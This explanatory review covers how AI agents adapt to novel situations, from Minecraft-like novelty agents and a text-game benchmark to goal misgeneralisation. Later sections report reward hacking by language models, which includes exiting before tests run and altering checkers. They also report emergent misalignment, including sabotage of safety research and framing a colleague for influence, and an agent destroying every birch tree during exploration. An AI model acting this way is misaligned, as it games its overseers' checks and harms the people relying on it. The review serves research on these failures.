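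The researchers also gave the agent correct knowledge of the fence in advance. It then took more steps to finish than when the fence was a surprise (an average of 94.8 instead of 90.4), but less time overall (67 seconds instead of 72). They suggest that the extra rule complicated planning and made the plans less efficient.

An outside team then wrote 180 scenarios without knowing how the agent worked, and didn't show them to the agent's developers. The agent detected 84.5% of the changes, with no false alarms. It noticed nearly all new kinds of object but only about two-thirds of changes to familiar ones. In one type of scenario, the team changed the material of the boundary walls. The agent had no beliefs about what walls were made of, so the change didn't contradict its expectations.

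Average task performance after the change ranged from 76% to 91% across six groups of scenarios. The paper also gives an overall average of 56%, which doesn't fit these figures. The agent mostly succeeded when its old plan still worked or needed only a small detour. It didn't investigate new objects, so it never discovered that a new type of tree gave more wood.

Goel and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the earlier agent, added ways to explore. If an action has only some of its expected effects, their agent corrects its description of the action and plans again. If nothing happens at all, it has several further options:

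- It repeats the action, in case the failure was an accident.
- It looks for a missing condition. If a tree no longer breaks, the agent may try again while holding a tool, because other materials require one.
- It tries other known actions on the same object, or the same action on a related object, such as an oak instead of a birch.
- It learns a new way to produce the missing effect by trial and error. It earns a reward when it reaches a state from which the planner can finish the task.

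In four scenarios designed so that only trial and error would work, this last option raised the success rate from 2% to 21%, 0% to 59%, 5% to 10% and 0% to 21%.

The main evaluation covered 288 changes, 216 of which the developers knew about while building the agent. Each change appeared in three series of 50 games, taking effect after the first 5 to 20 games. The table shows results for the basic agent, which has neither the detector for other characters' behaviour nor learning by trial and error. A series counts as correctly detected if the agent first reported a change after it happened.

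| Kind of change | Example | Series correctly detected | Pogo sticks made after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | A fence blocks access to trees | 95.9% | 82.9% |
| Attributes | Birch trees give no rubber | 86.7% | 58.5% |
| Others' actions | A rival trades, and the traders don't | 61.1% | 94.4% |
| Others' goals | A rival collects different materials | 70.0% | 81.2% |
| Relations | Traders appear in different areas | 96.3% | 48.4% |
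| Interactions | Traders are sometimes busy | 64.2% | 65.4% |
| Environment | Wind alters movement | 92.2% | 41.1% |

The agent detected changes in others' actions least reliably, but it made the most pogo sticks after those changes because its usual plan still worked. It nearly always noticed changes in relations or in the environment, yet it finished fewer than half of those games, so noticing changes was rarely its main difficulty. The results give little support to Langley's hypothesis, since the agent did worse after changes to objects' attributes than after changes to interactions. That comparison is rough because the evaluators didn't make the changes equally disruptive.

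Across all ten categories, the basic agent correctly detected the change in 83.3% of series and made a pogo stick in 64.4% of games after the change. Adding both trial-and-error learning and the detector for other characters' behaviour gave the best detection rate, 88.7%, but the lowest completion rate, 61.9%. Goel and colleagues think the two additions interfered with each other. When the agent experimented, the other characters reacted, the detector reported their reactions as a further change, and the agent stopped to investigate. They ran each version only once, so differences of two or three points may not be reliable.

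The evaluators also ran a planner that couldn't handle novelty. It scored within 15% of the agent before the changes and did significantly worse after them. But the agent's score also fell, and the overall results omit the planner's later scores, so they don't show how much the novelty handling helped.

Exploration can be risky. In one repair, when birch trees stopped giving rubber, the learning agent cut down every birch so that the planner had to choose an oak. This solved the problem, and the trees were back in the next game. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that in an environment that is never reset, an agent that experiments like this might destroy every remaining way of doing its task.

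### What counts as novel

Muhammad and colleagues define something as new to an agent if the agent can't remember it and can't work it out from what it knows. By this definition, the changed walls were new only to the evaluators, because the agent had no way to represent the difference.

In these experiments, a "novel" change was unknown either to the agent alone or to its developers as well. Three-quarters of the changes in the larger evaluation were new only to the agent, so the developers could adjust their methods to them. The overall averages combine these with the 72 changes concealed from the developers. The earlier study is better evidence of how an agent handles changes its developers didn't know about, because an outside team wrote all 180 scenarios, although the agent was simpler.

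Even the concealed changes were limited to what the evaluators could program in Polycraft, and they fell into categories that the developers knew. The developers' general assumptions also suited the game. "Anything not marked unbreakable can be broken" is a good guess in Minecraft but would be a bad one for a robot in a museum. Goel and colleagues state that their agent can't handle entirely new categories of thing, so it would fail at a keypad much as the door robot would.

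The definition raises another difficulty for language models. A model may have read about nearly any rule an experimenter would think of, so it could succeed by remembering the rule rather than learning it.

### Simple rules when there are no probabilities

Sridharan recommends *decision heuristics* for open-world uncertainty, drawing on the work of the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer. These heuristics deliberately ignore some of the available information. One example is *tallying*, which counts the reasons for and against an action and weights them equally. Another is a *fast-and-frugal tree*, a short list of questions, each of which can lead directly to a decision.

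The door robot might first check whether an alarm is sounding. If so, it stops and calls someone. If not, it checks whether the handle moved, and if it didn't, the robot tries a gentle twist. If the handle moved but the door stayed shut, the robot pulls instead of pushing. This decision tree assigns no probabilities, and a person can read and correct it.

Ignoring information can improve decisions because estimates from a small sample contain a lot of error, and a model with many adjustable parts fits the error along with the pattern. In a well-known 2009 study, Victor DeMiguel, Lorenzo Garlappi and Raman Uppal compared 14 ways of optimising an investment portfolio with dividing the money equally, and found that none was consistently better. They estimated that with 25 assets, the standard method would need about 3,000 months of data to outperform equal division.

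Sridharan's own evidence comes from agents that must cooperate with teammates they have never met. His group combined logical reasoning with sets of fast-and-frugal trees that predict what each teammate will do. He reports that these agents adapted to unexpected changes in the team and outperformed leading alternatives, using about 5,000 training examples instead of several hundred thousand.

Researchers who favour large learned models have a strong historical argument. In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton argued that building human knowledge into AI systems tends to help at first, but that general methods of search and learning overtake such systems as computing becomes cheaper. A simple decision tree has human knowledge built in, because a person chooses its questions based on the cues they expect to matter. The door robot's tree has no branch for a palm reader, whereas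 a model trained on pictures from the whole web may at least recognise one.

A partial answer from Gigerenzer's approach is to keep many heuristics and choose among them by testing them on new populations. But testing them requires examples from the new setting, which the agent may not yet have.

Sridharan would use large models as one tool among several. He accepts that they predict very well in well-defined tasks, but objects that they learn in large batches and can behave arbitrarily in truly new situations. A simple rule does seem better in the first minutes after a surprise, when the agent mainly needs to avoid harm, but it may not help much with learning the new rules. Language models can do some of this learning without retraining, by recording what happened and consulting the record on the next attempt.

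### Learn2Play Bench

*Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tests how well agents notice that old knowledge has failed and learn what replaces it. The researchers wrote 20 text games with hidden rules, some of which contradict common sense. In an office game, for example, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and hard work doesn't. An agent sees its situation and a list of permitted actions, chooses one, reads the result, and receives a score at the end of the game. It then plays again, five times in most games and ten in the five hardest. Its weights never change, so any improvement has to come from what it keeps from earlier attempts.

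The researchers convert each score to a percentage of a reference score, which is the best possible score where they could establish it. They report four measures:

- The best score in each series of attempts, averaged over series.
- The average score over all attempts.
- The *learning gain*, which is the average of the last few attempts minus the average of the first few.
- The *learning slope*, which is the slope of the straight line that best fits the scores, in points per attempt.

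If an agent scores 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 on five successive attempts, its best score is 60, its average is 40, its gain is 30 (the average of the last two attempts minus the average of the first two) and its slope is 10 points per attempt. The five hardest games together count as much as the other fifteen.

The table shows some of the results. OpenCode, Claude Code and Codex are *harnesses*, software that gives a language model tools, memory and a loop for acting.

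| Player | Best | Average | Gain | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 with OpenCode | 80.1 | 61.0 | 23.0 | 5.22 |
| GPT-6 Astra with OpenCode | 76.2 | 56.1 | 23.8 | 5.88 |
| Claude Opus 5 with OpenCode | 74.5 | 53.8 | 21.3 | 5.13 |
| Claude Opus 5 with Claude Code | 81.8 | 62.3 | 27.1 | 6.59 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max with OpenCode | 72.5 | 51.1 | 25.2 | 6.30 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with OpenCode | 57.0 | 41.1 | 14.5 | 3.71 |
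| GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex | 74.3 | 54.8 | 22.2 | 5.66 |
| GPT-5 Mini with OpenCode | 34.0 | 22.3 | 9.2 | 1.83 |
| Best human in each game | 84.3 | 53.5 | 21.6 | 7.33 |
| All humans | 43.6 | 31.2 | 10.4 | 2.72 |

Among the models that used OpenCode, Opus 5.5 had the highest scores and Qwen 3.8 Max improved the most. An agent that starts well has less room to improve, so neither the scores nor the rates of improvement are enough to rank agents by how well they learn.

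The stronger agents tended to treat their ideas as guesses to test. In one game, the player chooses dishes for a king whose tastes are hidden. Kimi K3 compared the dishes the king had accepted and concluded that sourness didn't matter. It then ruled out temperature and tested saltiness. In one run, GPT-5 Mini kept serving the first dish on the menu, although the king had accepted some dishes in that position and rejected others.

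Understanding a rule wasn't always enough to succeed. In a game about a haunted inn, Opus 5 knew which guests couldn't stay next to each other, but it assigned rooms one at a time and had no safe room left for the last guest.

The typical student did worse than nearly every agent. Li and colleagues emphasise that the best humans had higher peak scores than any agent, but they chose the best of 21 to 30 students separately for each game and compared them with an agent's average over three series. The students also weren't allowed to write programs, which some agents used to work out hidden formulas.

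Li and colleagues compared the three best students in each game with Opus 5 agents that used six ways of keeping experience. The students changed their actions more from one attempt to the next, with an average similarity of 0.54 between their action sequences, compared with 0.66 for the agents. After a score fell, the students set a new personal record on the next attempt in 13 of 39 cases (33%), and the agents did so in 52 of 238 (22%). The agents seem to settle too early on a strategy that works fairly well.

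### When the game changes but its rules don't

In half of the games, the characters, menus or layouts change between attempts while the rules stay the same. Li and colleagues also ran these games without the changes, for ten attempts each, and compared the learning slopes.

| Agent | Slope when the game repeats | Slope when its details change |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 with OpenCode | 4.10 | 3.51 |
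| Kimi K3 with OpenCode | 4.19 | 3.31 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 with OpenCode | 4.90 | 2.23 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash with OpenCode | 4.49 | 2.34 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max with OpenCode | 3.16 | 3.57 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex | 2.51 | 2.71 |

Sonnet 5 learned fastest when the game repeated, but its rate of improvement fell by more than half when the details changed, while Opus 5's fell by only a seventh. In the office game, Opus 5 had learned which objects on a boss's desk went with which preferences. When it met new bosses, it looked at their desks, usually chose well at once, and reached the highest possible score of 137. Sonnet 5 used up actions testing each new boss and scored 67.

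An agent can do well in a repeating game by remembering that the third dish was safe, but when the menu changes, it has to know why that dish was safe. Sonnet 5's better performance in repeating games is therefore weak evidence of how well its knowledge would carry over.

Each agent had only three series per game. In the games with changing details, the slope typically varied by one to two points between series, so the small drop for Opus 5 and the small rises for Qwen and Codex could easily be chance. Sonnet 5's drop of 2.67 points is harder to attribute to chance. The test also never changes a rule once the agent has learned it. The old knowledge that fails here is the model's common sense about offices and kings, and an agent might be good at replacing that but slow to give up a rule it had discovered itself.

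### Raw histories and summarised lessons

Li and colleagues also compared ways of keeping experience, including several stored-skill and memory methods that other researchers had tested on ordinary tasks. One version of the agent kept nothing between attempts, another kept a record of every action and result, and the rest condensed that record. The table gives the average score, then the learning slope.

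| What the agent kept | Kimi K3 | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 31.9 (0.42) | 36.6 (−1.08) |
| Complete histories | 48.0 (4.69) | 48.2 (2.87) |
| Lessons from each attempt (Reflexion) | 40.4 (3.35) | 48.8 (2.93) |
| Rewritten instructions (EvoTest) | 48.0 (1.01) | 51.3 (2.52) |
| A bank of reasoning lessons (ReasoningBank) | 40.1 (2.59) | 45.3 (2.85) |
| Routines from successes (Agent Workflow Memory) | 37.0 (0.62) | 37.8 (0.43) |

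The complete histories had a functional utility of about 16 points for Kimi K3 and 12 for Opus 5. They matched or beat every kind of summary on all four measures with Kimi K3, but came first on none with Opus 5.

A summary can do harm by turning weak evidence into a firm rule. In a game about making gems, one run of EvoTest tried combining only one pair of gems, jade and opal, and it failed. EvoTest then instructed the agent never to combine gems of that grade or the next in later attempts. Its scores stopped at 83 out of a possible 791. An agent with the complete record could have seen that the rule rested on one failure.

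The complete record doesn't prevent this mistake, however. An OpenCode run that could still consult its earlier games reached a similar conclusion after a failed combination and kept repeating a plan worth 426. Li and colleagues say that the EvoTest case doesn't prove that summarising caused the difference in average scores. Agent Workflow Memory did poorly because it learns only from successful attempts, and in a game with hidden rules, failures contain much of the information.

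Keeping complete histories also requires much more processing. Kimi K3 processed about 1.26 million tokens (short pieces of text) per attempt with complete histories, compared with 0.14 million with EvoTest. Ten attempts at a game may fit into a model's working context, but months of work would not. Li and colleagues suggest linking each short written rule to the events it came from, so that an agent can read the rule and check the evidence when a prediction fails.

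### Adaptation by a model and its harness together

GPT-5.6 Sol's average score rose from 41.1 to 54.8 when Li and colleagues replaced OpenCode with Codex, the harness made by the model's developer. When they switched Opus 5 to Claude Code, its score rose by 8.5 points and its estimated cost per attempt fell from $2.57 to $0.65. They attribute these improvements to companies training their models on their own harnesses and designing those harnesses for the models.

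A harness can also make a model perform worse. GPT-5 Mini averaged 22.3 with OpenCode and 30.5 with a simple loop that kept nothing between attempts. OpenCode lets the model decide when to review its notes or write a program, which seems to help only models that make those decisions well.

A larger effect appeared on ARC-AGI-3, a set of visual games without instructions, all of which humans can solve. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best leading model scored 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July. In September, the foundation reported two scores for GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The model scored 62.7% on the standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, and 99.9% on a harness with features OpenAI had designed to manage the model's context.

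The 37-point difference between the two measurements came from the software around the model, including how that software handled the record of what had already happened. The model itself didn't learn anything between them. The foundation uses the lower figure to compare models, which is sensible because the conditions are the same for all of them. The higher figure is more useful to someone who plans to use Astra with OpenAI's harness.

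Neither figure measures how well the model adapts by itself, because it couldn't play at all without a harness. Astra's average of 56.1 on Learn2Play Bench calls for the same caution, because Li and colleagues ran Astra only with the OpenCode harness. The score could reflect a limit of the model, a poor fit with the harness, or both.

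## When skill carries over but the intended goal does not

An agent playing Learn2Play Bench gets a score after every game, so it can learn that it has been pursuing the wrong goal. Most agents get no such score after training, and they may keep skilfully pursuing a goal that nobody intended.

Suppose the door robot learns to deliver parcels in the first building, where every floor has a reception desk at the far end of the corridor. It earns a reward whenever a parcel reaches the desk. In the second building, the desks are halfway along. If the robot can't open the doors there, its skill has failed to carry over. If it opens every door, drives past the desk and leaves the parcel at the end of the corridor, its skill has carried over but the intended goal hasn't. This is called *goal misgeneralisation*. It differs from a shortcut about facts, such as judging doors by their signs, because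 the robot may predict everything in the building correctly and still take the parcel to the wrong place.

### Why training can't choose between two goals

In the first building, a robot that aims for the desk and one that aims for the end of the corridor drive the same routes and earn the same rewards. The rewards therefore can't reinforce one goal more than the other.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) states this formally. Let U be the intended goal and W another goal, and suppose that exactly the same policies are best for U and W in every training situation. An agent that pursues W as well as possible will then look perfect throughout training, but it will fail in any new situation where every policy that is best for W is very bad for U. The proof shows that training can produce such an agent, but not how likely this is.

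Whether an agent is likely to learn a substitute goal depends on which goal is easier to learn with the given network and training method. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, expected agents to learn substitutes that involve simpler features or that are achieved more often on the way to the intended goal. They also point out that this failure requires training varied enough to produce robust skills. A robot that has only memorised a series of movements will get stuck in the new building whichever goal it has learned.

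### The CoinRun experiment

In CoinRun, one of the Procgen games, the player starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points, and nothing else earns a reward. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, then tested it on levels with the coin in a random place. The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

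An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes hit it by accident, so a high success rate doesn't by itself show that the intended goal carried over. A later paper, *CoinRun* (2023), repeated the experiment with 100,000 training levels. The trained agent collected the moved coin in 59.1% of levels, while a baseline agent, included to show how often a player gets the coin in passing, collected it in 55.5%. Even the 3.6-point difference could come from the trained agent being better at avoiding monsters and not getting stuck.

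Langosco and colleagues then trained more agents, placing the coin at random in some of the training levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels made the agents much more likely to go for the coin in the test, and doing it in more levels helped further. In those levels, running past the coin brought no reward, so the two goals no longer led to the same reward.

The remedy worked because the researchers knew what to vary. Procgen's levels already differed in many other ways, and that variety had taught the agent to handle new obstacles without teaching it to seek the coin. Even when researchers vary the right feature, small variations may not be enough. In a maze game, the researchers trained agents to find cheese that was always somewhere in the upper right corner. They enlarged the area where it could appear, but the agents kept relying on its usual location until the area was quite large.

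### An agent that does worse than chance

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in an order it didn't know. It received a reward for each correct visit and a penalty for each wrong one. During training, a partner that knew the order often went ahead of the agent, and the agent learned to follow it.

The researchers then replaced the partner with one that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent kept following it and incurring penalties, even though its observations included the rewards it had just received. It scored far worse than an agent that moved at random. When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, a failure of skill that does much less damage.

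Training with a wider range of partners might prevent this, but developers would have to anticipate which kinds of partner matter. Shah and colleagues also discuss agents that keep track of every goal consistent with their training and ask a person when those goals call for different actions. The parcel robot would then stop and ask at the first desk that wasn't at the end of a corridor. But so many goals fit the same training that the robot might ask about nearly everything.

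### When language models learn to cheat

The reward was correct in these experiments, but researchers studying language models have mostly looked at flawed rewards. *Reward hacking* means earning a reward without doing the intended task. For example, a coding agent rewarded for passing tests might make its program exit before the tests run. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that a flawed reward and a misgeneralised goal can occur together. A model rewarded for cheating at coding may also learn something that affects its behaviour on other tasks.

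Anthropic studied this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). According to Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Anthropic's researchers told models about possible cheats, either in their instructions or through extra training on invented documents, and then used reinforcement learning on coding tasks where the cheats worked. Models that learned to cheat also misbehaved in unrelated tests. The misbehaviour included sabotage of safety research and reasoning about harmful goals, according to Jose and Stastny (2026) in *Shallow Beliefs*. The spread of one narrow fault into general bad behaviour is called *emergent misalignment*.

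Yudelson and Ivanov's *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes three remedies that worked in Anthropic's study. The first two were preventing the cheating and adding varied safety training. The third was *inoculation prompting*, in which the training instructions tell the model that cheating is acceptable in this case. The model still learns to cheat, but the cheating no longer spreads to other kinds of misbehaviour.

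Outside researchers don't have Anthropic's models or training tasks, and their attempts to reproduce the result have had mixed success. Golechha and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, used four open models. Most of their training runs produced cheating, but the wider misbehaviour was inconsistent. One of the worst models misbehaved 12.8% of the time on average over six tests. One test accounted for 10.8 of those 12.8 points. In it, a trading assistant could gain influence by framing a colleague, and the model did so 65% of the time. In a second training run of the same model, the rate was 39%. Inoculation prompting had no clear benefit.

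Jose and Stastny found a clearer effect in Llama-3.3-70B. They gave it coding problems with deliberately wrong tests, so that it had to cheat to pass. The runs that learned to cheat without inoculation prompts scored between 0.25 and 0.36 on a combination of ten measures of misbehaviour. The runs with inoculation prompts scored close to models that had never learned to cheat.

They also tried to inoculate the model in advance by training it on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find faults. The model came to speak well of reward hacking, even when challenged. But after it learned to cheat, its runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55, worse than with no preparation. Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents strengthened an existing association between cheating and misbehaviour. The model's stated beliefs were therefore a poor guide to how later training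 would affect it.

Yudelson and Ivanov found that learning to cheat led to almost no broader misalignment. They trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B on a wider range of coding tasks and let the models discover the cheats themselves. Both models then cheated more often on unfamiliar tasks too, but they scored about zero on the six misalignment tests from Anthropic's study, except on one that Kimi sometimes failed even before this training. Both models can become broadly misaligned, as they did after supervised fine-tuning on bad examples. Yudelson and Ivanov think the invented documents in earlier studies may have linked cheating to a malicious character. The models, tasks and training settings also differed between the studies, so the cause of the different results is uncertain.

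Cheating can carry over from one stage of training to the next. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) used arithmetic puzzles in which a model could either find the answer or alter the program that checked it. They first fine-tuned models on about 15,600 solutions from a stronger model, keeping only those that passed the check. About 1.2% of these had passed by cheating. After reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B cheated on 96% of the puzzles, and it also cheated on other coding tasks. Of eight models that skipped the fine-tuning, only two learned to cheat during reinforcement learning. Llama3.1-8B hardly cheated even after the fine-tuning, so a small number of bad examples doesn't have this effect on every model.

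Remedies can also hide misbehaviour without removing it. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (*Conditional misalignment*, 2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% harmless conversation. The model's answers to ordinary questions were misaligned less than 0.4% of the time, but the rate was 22.3% when the instructions asked for answers in the form of Python code. Further training on 10,000 harmless examples didn't remove the effect. After inoculation prompting, harmless instructions that resembled the inoculating one could trigger misbehaviour. These experiments tested answers in conversation after supervised fine-tuning, not agents acting over many steps. The effect was generally weaker when the models were trained on their own answers or on examples with written reasoning, which is closer to how developers train agents.

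### Whether it helps to say that an agent has a goal

A sceptic might object that the word "goal" adds nothing to these descriptions. Saying that the CoinRun agent's goal is to reach the end only redescribes its running to the right. Someone can invent a goal afterwards to fit any behaviour, for example by saying that a robot stuck in a corner has the goal of staying there.

In one of the usual definitions, from Shah and colleagues, an agent's behaviour is consistent with a goal if we can view the behaviour as performing some task well. This draws on the *intentional stance*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term for explaining a system's behaviour by treating it as if it had beliefs and aims. Under this definition, the agent doesn't need to desire the goal or represent it internally, and several goals may fit the same behaviour.

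To rule out agents that are not pursuing a goal, such as a stuck robot, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of an agent's path. They calculate how probable the path would be if the agent were pursuing some goal and if it were following an arbitrary rule. In a small grid, the probability of being goal-directed was above 99.9% for an agent that always went to the goal's old location and about 7% for one that got lost when its starting point moved. The method requires assumptions about which goals are likely, and the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

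The main reply to the sceptic is that attributing a goal to an agent helps us predict its behaviour in settings nobody has tried. In CoinRun, "go right" and "go to the wall" both explained everything the agent had done. To tell them apart, the researchers made the end wall passable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept going right. The test shows that "go right" predicts the agent's behaviour better than "go to the wall", but the sceptic can still call moving right a habit rather than a goal.

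Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, provide stronger evidence. They trained agents to reach an object of a certain colour and shape in a maze, sometimes followed by a second stage with a different object. They then put the agents in mazes with two objects and recorded which one each agent reached first, for 276 pairs of objects. If an agent's preferences are consistent, each object should have a score s such that

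probability of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e^(s_B − s_A))

For example, if A's score is 2 higher than B's, the agent should choose A about 88% of the time. Brown and Young calculated the scores from three-quarters of the data and used them to predict which object an agent would choose more often in each remaining pair. They were right for 89.7% of those pairs, although nothing in training had required consistent preferences.

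They could also predict much of this from an agent's training history alone. A model fitted to agents trained in one stage also worked for agents trained in two, whose preferences still showed the influence of the first stage. But all the agents had the same kind of network, so the pattern may not hold for other kinds. Brown and Young's agents chose mainly by shape, whereas an agent in one of Langosco and colleagues' mazes chose by colour. It had been trained to reach a yellow line, and it preferred a yellow gem to a red line 89% of the time.

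Attributing a goal to an agent can also lead to wrong predictions. If Yudelson and Ivanov's models had acquired a general goal of earning reward, they should have cheated wherever cheating earned reward. They often missed easy chances to cheat in tasks unlike those they had trained on, so the researchers describe them as having learned a collection of tricks. We can predict more of those models' behavior from that description than from a single goal.

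### Measuring the gain against the intended goal

Functional utility depends on whose goal defines performance. Suppose a delivered parcel is worth 1 to the robot's owners, one still on the robot is worth 0, and one left at the end of the corridor, where anyone might take it, is worth −1. In the second building, an untrained robot delivers 10% of its parcels and keeps the rest, for an average of 0.10. A trained robot leaves 40% at the end of the corridor and gets stuck while still carrying the others, for an average of −0.40, so its training has a functional utility of −0.50.

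The owners might respond by giving the robot more practice with unfamiliar doors. If it then gets 95% of its parcels to the end of the corridor, the functional utility falls to −1.05, although the robot has become much better at opening doors. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) makes the same point about agents that plan with a world model. A more accurate model helps them plan more competently for the wrong goal, so methods that usually improve generalisation may be "ineffective or harmful".

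A flawed measure of success can hide such a loss. Almost all of the solutions from Khalifa and colleagues' Qwen model passed the check, but the model solved at most 4% of the puzzles properly. The parcel robot's owners could have discovered its goal by moving one desk in the first building.
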